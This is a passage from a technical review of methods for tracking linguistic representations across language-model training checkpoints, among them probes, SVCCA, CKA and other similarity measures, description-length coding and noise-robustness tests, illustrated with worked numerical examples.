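The trained model may also fail on random vectors because training moves the embeddings of real words away from their random starting points, which leaves a random vector unlike anything the model normally processes. The model could still use context for real words. The switched sentences avoid this problem, but in the newspaper text a word's usual category nearly always matches its position, so the probe could learn to rely on either. Its answers on "The happy is dog" show which of the two is easier to extract from the hidden states, which may still contain the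 information from context even if the probe doesn't use it.

Anand and colleagues also trained a small six-layer masked model on an artificial language, which let them control what the model could memorize. Each example had a string such as "dog is happy", followed by one of its two content words as a query. The correct response was "happy dog dog" for the query "dog" and "happy happy happy" for "happy". The model therefore had to determine whether the query was a noun or an adjective, either from its position relative to "is" or from memory. In the main experiments, 10% of the words could be either a noun or an adjective.

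As in the MultiBERTs, the ability to handle random vectors appeared early, then vanished when a probe on the embeddings began to separate nouns from adjectives. The effect of ambiguity also matched the explanation. The model memorized the categories of almost all the unambiguous words when 1% of words were ambiguous, but used context even for unambiguous words when 50% were ambiguous.

Anand and colleagues then reset all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps, so that storing categories there was useless. The model learned to handle unfamiliar vectors almost perfectly and kept the ability. This fits their account, but the resets also gave the model constant practice with random vectors, so the result doesn't rule out the other explanation. When they stopped the resets partway through training, the model memorized common words and could still categorize unfamiliar ones from context.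 So storing categories doesn't necessarily destroy the ability to infer them. Even with ordinary training, most of the small models kept using context to some extent for real words. The evidence fits a shift in the balance between the two methods better than it fits one replacing the other.

The role of word frequency is less clear. According to the project page, information moves down to earlier layers when a few words are very common and most are rare, as in natural language. When all words are equally common, it appears in the early layers immediately because the model memorizes the categories. But the paper reports that models trained on equally common words relied on context more than the other models. The two accounts may describe different settings, but neither resolves the conflict.

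Blevins and colleagues' results on transfer between languages offer some independent support. Probes on most of XLM-R's layers did fairly well when trained and tested on the same language. When they were trained on one language and tested on another, such as Japanese and English, probes on layers 0 to 4 often did much worse than the rest. We would expect this if the lower layers store grammatical facts with individual words, since Japanese and English share few of them. Blevins and colleagues suggest that the later layers represent different languages more similarly, which is compatible with this explanation.

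### What a steady score can hide

For the MultiBERTs, the best tagging score changes little after step 20,000, but how the model arrives at the tag may change a great deal. A probe that detects "noun" may be using the result of a computation over the sentence at step 20,000, but mostly a fact stored with the word at step 2 million, which is closer to a dictionary entry than to syntax. A single onset for "parts of speech" does not distinguish between the two, and this difference alone could make an experiment that edits the hidden states at one layer succeed at one checkpoint and fail at another.

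Researchers can check for such a shift with fairly little compute, because one pass through the model produces the hidden states of every layer. The difference in probe performance between the best layer and layer 0 at each checkpoint shows how much context adds to the syntactic information already in the embeddings. Testing the same probes on ambiguous words, such as "mail", shows whether the model can still override a word's usual category.

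Whether information moves between layers is harder to determine. The project page describes later layers as teaching earlier ones, but none of the experiments tested this. The lower layers could instead learn the categories directly from the prediction loss. Transformer layers also add their results to their input instead of replacing it, so a category stored in the embedding may still be decodable at layer 7 even if no layer in between processed it. For the same reason, the layer where a label is easiest to decode needn't be the one that computes or uses it. Identifying the layers that do requires interventions.

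It is also uncertain whether syntax moves downwards in autoregressive models. Anand and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B on syllogisms ("All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are ..."). Its accuracy with an unfamiliar vector in place of X rose early and then fell below chance, while its accuracy with ordinary letters became almost perfect. This resembles the result with random vectors in the MultiBERTs, but it concerns reasoning and doesn't show which layers are involved. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that in Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on a word's base form fell with depth and over training. Models may still come to store categories with words, since a hidden state can keep a word's category while losing its identity. But storing more information about words won't necessarily make the words themselves easier to decode.

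## Comparing representations over training with SVCCA

Probing a hundred checkpoints means training at least a hundred probes for each task. Researchers can instead train one separate network on the task, such as part-of-speech tagging, and measure how closely each checkpoint's hidden states resemble that network's. The two networks may encode the same distinction along different directions, so researchers can't compare their hidden states number by number. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), a measure that finds the matching directions.

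### How the measure works

Both networks process the same $N$ tokens. The hidden states from one layer of each network form a matrix with one row per token, $A$ for the first network and $B$ for the second. The researcher subtracts the average from each column. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions in each matrix by how much the tokens vary along them. The researcher keeps the top directions that together account for 99% of the variance and drops the rest, which Raghu and colleagues consider mostly noise. This leaves two smaller matrices, $A'$ and $B'$.

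Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $A'$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $B'$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens. It goes on to the next-best pair, which must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller matrix has no directions left:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(A'w_i,\ B'v_i), \qquad A'w_i \perp A'w_j,\quad B'v_i \perp B'v_j \quad \text{for } j < i$$

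The SVCCA score is the average of these $k$ correlations, from 0 for unrelated states to 1 for a perfect match:

$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(A,B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

Suppose two models have hidden states of only two numbers each, and produce these for four words:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 1) | (0, 20) |
| key | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| are | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| is | (−1, −1) | (0, −20) |

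In model A, the first number separates nouns from verbs and the second separates plural from singular. Model B has the same states, rotated by 45 degrees and enlarged, with the second number then multiplied by ten. Neither of B's numbers has a correlation stronger than 0.71 with either of A's. But adding B's second number to ten times its first gives 20, 20, −20, −20, which separates nouns from verbs. Subtracting ten times the first from the second gives 20, −20, 20, −20, which separates plural from singular. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, and CCA treats the two models as identical.

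The 99% cut makes the full method less indifferent to stretching. B's second number holds 99.01% of the variance, so the cut removes the first, and "key" and "are" become indistinguishable. The score is still 1, because model A has a direction that matches the one left in B. (The appendix to *SVCCA* applies the 99% to the singular values instead of their squares. That rule would keep both directions here, so a study should report which version it used.)

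Four tokens would be far too few in practice. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps, as CCA does, gives the same score to every layer with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. CCA therefore can't distinguish between layers of 768 dimensions when they are compared on 500 tokens.

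### An LSTM and its taggers

*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) was the first study of how a neural language model's encoding of linguistic categories develops during training. Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer LSTM to predict the next word, making 50 passes (epochs) over 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They also trained a one-layer LSTM tagger for each of five sets of labels. After every epoch, they ran the language model on 191,000 test tokens and compared its layers with those of the finished taggers.

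| Labels | Number of labels | Tagger's training text | Accuracy, next word | Accuracy, current word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal parts of speech | 17 | Wikipedia | 50% | 93% |
| Penn Treebank parts of speech | 36 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 51% | 95% |
| Semantic tags, coarse | 14 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 55% | 91% |
| Semantic tags, fine | 67 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 50% | 88% |
| Topic | 100 | Wikipedia | 36% | 37% |

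The semantic tags divide words by meaning as well as grammar. For instance, a comma gets one tag where it means "and" and another where it means "or". A word's topic is the Wikipedia article it comes from.

The main comparison uses taggers that predict the tag of the next word before reading it. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the language model's hidden state at "cabinet" is used to predict "are". An ordinary tagger's state at that point identifies "cabinet" as a noun, whereas a next-tag predictor's state is used to predict an auxiliary. Predicting the next tag is closer to the language model's task, so it is more reasonable to expect similar hidden states.

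In the LSTM layers, the language model most closely resembled the tagger for universal parts of speech. It resembled the semantic taggers less and the topic tagger least, and the topic tagger's score took the longest to settle. As a control, Saphra and Lopez trained taggers on shuffled labels. These taggers still resembled the language model somewhat. The real topic tagger scored below its shuffled control throughout training, although its score rose over time. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the language model discards the long-range context needed for topic early in training and later learns to keep more of it.

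The embeddings, by contrast, started out very similar to the taggers' embeddings and then became less so. Saphra and Lopez infer that the network first learns simple properties of words that help with any language task, then replaces them with ones that suit word prediction. The first LSTM layer also at first became less similar to all the taggers, then more similar again.

To find out how high a score could reasonably go, they compared the model at each epoch with the final state of a second language model that had the same design and training text but different initial weights. The similarity rose to only about 0.64. This is a more useful ceiling than the theoretical maximum of 1, because a tagger is unlikely to resemble the language model more than another language model does. A score of 0.32, for example, would be half the score expected from a near-copy. The 0.64 ceiling comes from one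 design and one pair of initial weights, so other studies need to measure their own.

### Why were the probes flat?

Saphra and Lopez also trained ordinary probes, each a small network with one nonlinear layer, on the language model after each epoch. The probes' scores stayed nearly flat, whether they predicted the current word's tag or the next word's, while the language model's predictions improved and its hidden states moved towards their final form. Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes are ineffective for studying learning dynamics.

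That conclusion is too broad. The first measurement came at the end of the first epoch, after the LSTM had processed 227 million tokens, or about 160,000 updates with batches of 40 sequences of 35 tokens. In the BERTs that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues retrained, probe scores rose most steeply before step 10,000 and before 133 million tokens. The LSTM could have had a similar steep rise well before the first measurement.

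The probes also had little room to improve. They were nonlinear and had plenty of labels (at least 665,000 tokens), like the probes that did almost as well on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM as on a trained model. A sentence can usually continue in several ways, which limits how well any probe can predict the next word's tag. Even a network trained specifically to predict it was right only about half the time.

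Alternatively, the flat curves may have been correct. After "The keys to the cabinet are on the", a model can keep getting better at choosing "table" over other nouns without getting better at predicting that a noun comes next. The loss would fall and the hidden states would change, but they would contain no new part-of-speech information for a probe to detect.

The experiment shows that a powerful probe with ample labels reveals little about training after the first epoch. As Saphra and Lopez point out, SVCCA also has a practical advantage because each tagger needs to be trained only once. Their SVCCA comparisons took hours, while the probes for the next word's tag took days.

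### Does similarity to a tagger mean syntax?

Two networks that read the same words will share some features whatever their tasks, as the shuffled-label taggers show, so similarity should be measured as the margin over the shuffled control. But given the topic result, this control isn't a true lower limit. A network that memorizes arbitrary labels probably has to keep a lot of detail about individual words, as a language model does, while a topic tagger can discard most of it. The language model could then resemble the memorizing network more than the topic tagger, even if it contained plenty of information about topic.

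The shuffled-label control may also vary from one network to the next. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of image classifiers on either correct or shuffled labels. Networks trained on the same shuffled labels were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on correct labels. If taggers behave similarly, a researcher should average over several shuffled controls.

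Averaging over directions also makes the SVCCA score less sensitive to changes in a few of them. Suppose each layer keeps 200 directions after the 99% cut. A linear classifier needs at most 16 directions to separate 17 parts of speech. If the correlations for all 16 went from 0 to 1 during training and nothing else changed, the score would rise by only 0.08. A larger rise must involve features that a tagger and a language model share for other reasons, such as the identity of recent words.

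The ranking of the labels is also somewhat uncertain. The language model and the taggers for universal parts of speech and topic were trained on the same Wikipedia text, while the semantic taggers were trained on another corpus, so some of the gap between parts of speech and semantic tags may come from the difference in text. When Saphra and Lopez repeated the comparison on text from that other corpus, similarities were generally higher, but the curves kept their shapes. When they used taggers for the current word instead of the next one, similarity to the universal part-of-speech tagger fell sharply, and the tagger for the finer Penn Treebank tags had the highest similarity.

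The comparison between parts of speech and topic is fairer, since both taggers used the same articles. However, topic may develop late only in this task. In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' BERTs, a newsgroup's topic could be identified early in training, but that is probably easier than identifying a Wikipedia article, where the tagger's accuracy was only 37% even on its training data.

SVCCA is no better than a probe at showing that a model uses syntax. Saphra and Lopez mention translation systems that produced the wrong tense even though a probe could recover the right one from their hidden states. SVCCA could not have exposed this mismatch because it doesn't use the model's output.

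### Weighting the directions

Morcos and colleagues found that many canonical correlations keep changing after a network's performance has converged, both in image classifiers and in recurrent language models. They also found that the 100 directions that had settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 that had settled least soon lost their correlation with later states. They regard the unstable directions as noise that the network doesn't need. If so, some of the late change in Saphra and Lopez's LSTM may also have been noise, and the probes' insensitivity to it would not be a flaw.

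A plain average gives noise and signal the same weight. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) instead gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original hidden states:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, a_j\rangle\right|$$

Here $h_i$ lists the tokens' values along the $i$th matched direction in $A$, and $a_j$ is the $j$th column of $A$. In a simulation with a known shared part and growing noise, the plain average increasingly underestimated the similarity, SVCCA did somewhat better, and PWCCA hardly changed.

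Kornblith and colleagues argued that a good measure should ignore rotation but not stretching, because the directions with the largest variance tend to be the ones that networks with different initial weights share. Their alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert B^\top A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, CKA asks whether tokens that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. In the example with four words, it gives 1 if model B is only rotated and enlarged, and 0.71 once the second number is stretched tenfold.

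To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different initial weights and matched each layer in one network to the most similar layer in another. They found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, 11.1% with PWCCA, and 9.9% or 15.1% with SVCCA, depending on whether they averaged the correlations or their squares. This result did much to discredit SVCCA, but it doesn't fully carry over to language models. When they repeated the test on Transformers, every measure did reasonably well and the differences were small.

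### Testing the measures against behaviour

A measure that matches layers correctly may still miss changes that affect what a model can do. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance, and checked when each measure showed a difference larger than that between two pretraining seeds. CKA did so only after they had removed 97% of the directions, by which point the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). PWCCA did so after about 55%, but it was too sensitive to the seed. It rated layer 7 of one BERT as closer to every other layer of the same network than to layer 7 of a BERT with another seed.

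They also tested orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and takes the distance that remains. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the differences in what the BERTs could do, where a higher number is better:

| What varied between the BERTs | Ability tested | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
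| seed and layer | inference probe | 0.876 | 0.763 | 0.862 |
| seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| seed and removed directions | sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| average over all language tests | | 0.557 | 0.544 | 0.580 |

Procrustes distance is the steadiest of the three measures, though their averages are close. The averages are low because all three measures poorly predicted how models from different pretraining seeds would handle unusual test sentences. The tests they passed most easily use probe accuracy as the standard, so those tests can't support Saphra and Lopez's recommendation to replace probes with similarity measures.

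That study did not include SVCCA, but *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared it with 23 other measures on six tests. For language models, CKA ranked first overall and SVCCA did not stand out. No measure was best in every setting. One test, which resembles the shuffled-label control, checks whether a measure can distinguish models trained on labels shuffled to different degrees. On BERTs trained to classify sentiment, SVCCA scored 0.64 and CKA 0.59, where 1 is perfect. So SVCCA isn't clearly worse than CKA for this purpose, though neither is reliable.

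### Similarity across recent checkpoints

Recent studies of checkpoints mostly use CKA and usually compare a model with its own final state. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) did this for five Pythia models, looking at what the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add to the hidden state. After 20% of training, CKA with the final checkpoint was 0.7 for attention and 0.8 for the feed-forward part in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but only about 0.5 in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. Earlier layers settled first in every model, as Raghu and colleagues had found in image networks. In Saphra and Lopez's LSTM, the lower layer settled slightly after the upper one, which they attribute to their larger training set.

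How much change remains depends on the measure. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes each layer by a dictionary of example states and measures how much two checkpoints' dictionaries overlap. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers reached their final dictionaries before training ended, and they did so in the last third of training. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compares 15 checkpoints from OLMo-2 1B's main training stage with the untrained model and finds a general trend but inconsistent values from one checkpoint to the next.

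A curve of similarity to the final checkpoint always ends at 1, because the last point compares the model with itself. It will therefore seem to converge even if the model was still changing quickly when training stopped. The curve also covers everything in the hidden states at once, so a rise could come from syntax, topic or the format of the text. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare small models trained on artificial grammars, warns that CKA doesn't identify which features two models share.

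A model can also keep learning while its similarity curve stays flat. *PRISM* (2026) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers. CKA stayed above 0.998 in every layer, although the models' benchmark scores improved. *PRISM* concludes that this stage works within the representations built by earlier training. That may be right, but Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the important changes could instead have been in directions with too little variance for CKA to detect. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that small models trained on artificial geography tasks kept gaining accuracy after the first 15% of training, although plots of their hidden states barely changed.

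De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found a late change that SVCCA and CKA cannot detect, even in principle. They paired each number in one model's hidden states with the most correlated number in another model's, then repeated this after randomly rotating one model's states. Rotation doesn't affect SVCCA or CKA, and it wouldn't affect this measure either if the individual numbers had no particular meaning.

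De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 checkpoints, in five sizes. Before training, the average correlation was 0.003 higher without the rotation, which could be chance. The difference grew to 0.014 by the end of training, mostly after about step 30,000, long after probe scores for syntax have usually levelled off. The effect is small but appeared in all five sizes. In twelve finished models, individual numbers also tracked whether a BLiMP sentence was grammatical slightly better than rotated ones did. They didn't run that test on the checkpoints, so it is unknown whether the late change involves grammar.

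None of these recent studies compares checkpoints with a tagger, so their curves are not specific to syntax. Saphra and Lopez's design could produce a curve that is, with a few changes. A researcher would train several taggers on real labels and several on shuffled ones, all on the same kind of text as the language model. They would then compare every checkpoint from step 0 onwards with both groups, using SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance, and plot the difference between the groups. If the three measures disagreed about when that difference appeared, its timing would depend more on the choice of measure than on the model.

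## Measuring description length when accuracy has levelled off

Codelength can distinguish two checkpoints when a probe reaches the same accuracy on both but needs far more labelled examples on one of them. Voita and Titov introduced it to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, where it measures how long a message must be to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

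### Sending the labels in blocks

Suppose Alice has a list of words with their hidden states and tags, and Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of $p$, an ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for it, so the average number of bits per tag is the probe's loss. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total has to include the bits used to send it. Otherwise Alice could use an enormous probe that had memorized every tag.

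The online code avoids sending the probe at all. Alice and Bob agree in advance on its design, its initial weights, its training procedure and a division of the $n$ labels into blocks. Alice sends the first block with a uniform code, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the probe on that block and get identical weights, so Alice can use it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, the total is

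$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Take 1,024 labels, 16 possible tags and five blocks, with invented losses for an early and a later checkpoint:

| Labels in block | Labels trained on | Early: bits per label | Early: total | Later: bits per label | Later: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 4.0 | 256.0 | 4.0 | 256.0 |
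| 64 | 64 | 2.0 | 128.0 | 1.0 | 64.0 |
| 128 | 128 | 1.2 | 153.6 | 0.5 | 64.0 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.6 | 153.6 | 0.35 | 89.6 |
| 512 | 512 | 0.3 | 153.6 | 0.3 | 153.6 |
| **1,024** | | | **844.8** | | **627.2** |

A uniform code for all the labels would take 4,096 bits. The two probes have the same loss on the last block, so a researcher who trained each on 512 labels and tested it on the other 512 would find no difference. The later checkpoint's code is still 217.6 bits shorter, because its probe reached that loss with fewer examples.

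Voita and Titov also split the online codelength into a part for the data and a part for the probe. Suppose a probe trained on all 1,024 labels has a loss of 0.25 bits per label at both checkpoints. The data part is then 256 bits, and the probe part is the remainder, which is 588.8 bits at the early checkpoint and 371.2 at the later one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give this split some justification in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They prove that if a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the remainder is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. Linear probes for syntax usually don't fit that closely, so for them the remainder is better read as a measure of how slowly the probe learns.

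### Charging for the weights directly

With the variational code, Alice does send the probe. She has to decide how precisely to send each weight, since extra digits cost bits and too few digits make the predictions worse. The solution is to learn a probability distribution $\beta$ over the weights instead of a single value for each. Alice and Bob also agree in advance on a prior distribution $\gamma$. The codelength is

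$$L_{\text{var}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma)$$

where the sum is the expected cost of the labels and the divergence is the cost of the probe:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\log_2\beta(\theta) - \log_2\gamma(\theta)\right]$$

To see where the divergence comes from, suppose Alice picks random weights $\theta$ from $\beta$ and sends them with a code based on $\gamma$, which takes $-\log_2\gamma(\theta)$ bits. Once Bob has the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, work out $\beta$ and recover the random bits she used to pick $\theta$. Alice could have used those $-\log_2\beta(\theta)$ bits to carry another message, so we subtract them from the code length.

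Suppose a single weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the probe doesn't need the weight, $\beta$ can equal the prior and the weight adds nothing to the codelength. If $\beta$ has mean 2, the weight adds 3.3 bits when its standard deviation can be 0.5 without harming the predictions, and 5.5 bits when it can be no more than 0.1. Minimizing the codelength therefore favours probes in which few weights have to be precise.

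### What codelength adds to accuracy

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with the random-tag control task. A large MLP probe on the embeddings scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, but the random tags took 267,000 bits with the variational code, compared with 163,000 for the real ones. The online code gave a similar gap. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten probe designs, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The variational training also removed units that the probe didn't need. In a probe on ELMo's first layer, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

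Codelength also separates trained from random networks. For labelling dependency arcs, accuracy was 94.0% on ELMo's first layer and 90.3% when the layers above the embeddings had random weights. The online code was 43% longer with the random weights. This gap looks larger than the accuracy gap partly because it is expressed as a ratio rather than a difference in percentage points. The probe's error rate, compared in the same way, was 62% higher with the random weights (9.7% against 6.0%).

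The two codes usually ranked layers and tasks similarly. One exception was coreference on ELMo's second layer, where the variational code was slightly shorter with random weights than with trained ones, but the online code was shorter with trained weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports a much larger disagreement for image networks, where the online code gave far better compression than the variational code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats that finding when explaining its use of codelength. Small probes seem to be less affected, but a study should still use the same code at every checkpoint.

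The online code is easier to add to an existing study because it only requires training the usual probe on growing subsets of the data. The variational code requires a different kind of probe but shows which weights the probe needs.

### Tags that go on compressing

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the variational codelength of linear probes throughout BERT's training and divided it by the value at step 0. For parts of speech, codelength kept falling after F1 had levelled off at around step 10,000. For coreference, question answering and inference, F1 rose little during training, but codelength still fell.

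Several changes could shorten the code for parts of speech without raising F1 much. The tags might become easier to separate, so that a simpler probe is enough. The probe might also assign higher probability to tags it already got right. If the probability of a correct tag rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its codelength falls from 0.74 to 0.15 bits, while F1 stays the same. Codelength also weights every word equally, unlike macro-F1, so the late improvement on nouns would affect codelength much more than F1.

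The published curves show the total codelength, which doesn't separate these explanations. Plotting the probe's codelength, the labels' codelength and plain accuracy over all words separately would help. If only the probe's codelength fell, for example, the model would be reorganizing tag information that the probe could already extract.

Codelength is more informative about the end of the curve than about its beginning. Like F1, it began to improve only several hundred steps after the prediction loss did.

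### How far the probe's directions turn

A linear probe for $c$ labels has $c$ weight vectors, and together these span a subspace of the hidden states, the part that the probe responds to. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the subspaces of two probes, $A$ and $B$, by principal subspace angles. They described each subspace by perpendicular unit vectors, collected in the matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and computed

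$$Q_A^\top Q_B = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad \phi_i = \arccos(\Sigma_{ii})$$

The smallest angle is between the two most closely aligned directions, one from each subspace. The next is between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. For example, two walls that meet at a right angle share only the vertical direction, so their angles are 0° and 90°. Unlike SVCCA, this method doesn't need both probes to process the same sentences, so it can compare probes for different tasks.

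The angles between probes on neighbouring checkpoints of one run were especially large in the first 100 steps. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when F1 was rising fastest, they were about 45° for checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. At the end, they were between 5° and 20° for checkpoints 100,000 steps apart, so the turning per step fell far more than the angles did. The probes kept turning after F1 settled.

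Some of the last 5° to 20° could be noise. Two probes trained on the same checkpoint from different starting weights would also differ a little, and the angle between them would provide a baseline. The unit vectors also discard the size of the weights, so a direction that barely affects the predictions counts as much as the most important one. If a frozen probe loses no accuracy between two late checkpoints, the turning doesn't matter much for decoding the labels.

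The subspaces for parts of speech and dependency relations overlapped strongly, and the coreference subspace initially overlapped with both. The named entity subspace overlapped more with the subspace for parts of speech than with the one for dependency relations. These patterns were already present at step 0, so they partly reflect which words carry which labels rather than anything the model has learned. They grew stronger between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and later weakened.

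Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that extra training on linguistic tasks may help most early in pretraining, before the subspaces specialize. They didn't test this, and overlapping directions could also make two tasks interfere with each other.

### Adding noise until the probe fails

Accuracy records which side of a probe's boundary each hidden state falls on, but not how far away it is. Reblitz-Richardson tests this distance by adding random noise to the hidden states until a trained probe fails. For a probe $f_\ell$ on layer $\ell$ that chooses between two classes, the critical noise is

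$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma \in \mathcal{S} : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $\mathcal{S}$ is a short list of noise levels (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, later extended to 30 and 100). The lower the critical noise, the more fragile the layer.

If every hidden state lies at a distance $m$ on the correct side of the boundary, accuracy under noise is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy falls to 0.6 when $\sigma$ is about $3.9m$. The true critical noise is therefore 3.9 for a margin of 1 and 7.9 for a margin of 2, but both are recorded as 10 when using the list of noise levels. Calculating the critical noise from the margins, as Reblitz-Richardson does in a later analysis, is better.

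On OLMo-2 1B, the study's probe for local grammatical errors had an accuracy, averaged over the layers, of 72% at its onset at step 6,000 and only 77% at step 36,000. A classifier that ignored word order reached 59%. The probe averages the hidden states of all the words in a sentence, which may blur information about order, so the plateau at 77% could be a limit of the probe rather than of the model.

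Reblitz-Richardson measured only accuracy for syntax, and ran the noise tests on probes for moral content. One of these probes distinguishes sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy was 94% by step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. Over the same period, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, so the distinction may have become more fragile.

Most of that fall came from the scale of the hidden states. The root mean square (RMS) of their entries was about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbed the late layers much less. To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the hidden states to the same RMS at every layer and checkpoint, retrained the probes and repeated the test. The ratio between late and early layers at step 36,000 dropped from about 7 to about 2. The average critical noise barely changed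 after accuracy had levelled off, rising from 13.8 to 15.0.

The results suggest that scale distorts comparisons between checkpoints at one layer as well as comparisons between layers. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that checkpoints at one layer can safely be compared without rescaling, but if rescaling every checkpoint removes a decline over time, the scale must have been changing over time. A study of training should therefore rescale the hidden states at each checkpoint, even if it probes only one layer.

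The method and the correction carry over to syntax, since the noise test works with any linear probe that separates two classes, but the moral curves don't. The closest comparison is probably a moral probe for sentences whose verdict depends on how the words combine, such as lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone. Its accuracy also levelled off at 77%. After that point, its critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8 without the correction but rose from 4.1 to 5.9 with it, so an uncorrected syntax curve could be just as misleading.

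Fragility may still show differences that accuracy does not. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. The moral probe's accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three cases. The corrected critical noise was 1.37 after the repeated statements, 1.75 after the tales and 1.87 after Darwin, but the evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the difference between the statements and the tales ran from 0.01 to 0.91.

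### Blocks, priors and the size of the dataset

If Alice had used two blocks of 512 in the example with 1,024 labels, the first would take 2,048 bits and the second 153.6 at either checkpoint, so the codelengths would be identical. Codelength can show that a probe learns from few examples only if the early blocks are small. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the total with each block.

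Very small blocks, by contrast, can make the probe overfit. A linear probe for 16 tags on 768-dimensional hidden states has about 12,300 weights, and after training on 64 labels it may be confidently wrong about the next ones. If it gives the correct tag a probability of 0.01, encoding that tag takes 6.6 bits, compared with 4 bits under the uniform code. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) found that overfitting on early blocks made some of their codes longer than the uniform code.

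The description length also depends on the order of the examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the same order in every experiment or averaging over several orders. For a curve over checkpoints, the blocks, the order and the probe's initial weights should be the same at every checkpoint.

Dataset size has a larger effect. Suppose Alice sends another 100,000 labels with each checkpoint, at 0.3 bits per label. The early codelength becomes 30,844.8 bits and the later one 30,627.2. The difference is still 217.6 bits, but the early code is now 0.7% longer than the later one instead of 35% longer. A curve of codelength relative to step 0 therefore depends partly on how many labels the researchers used.

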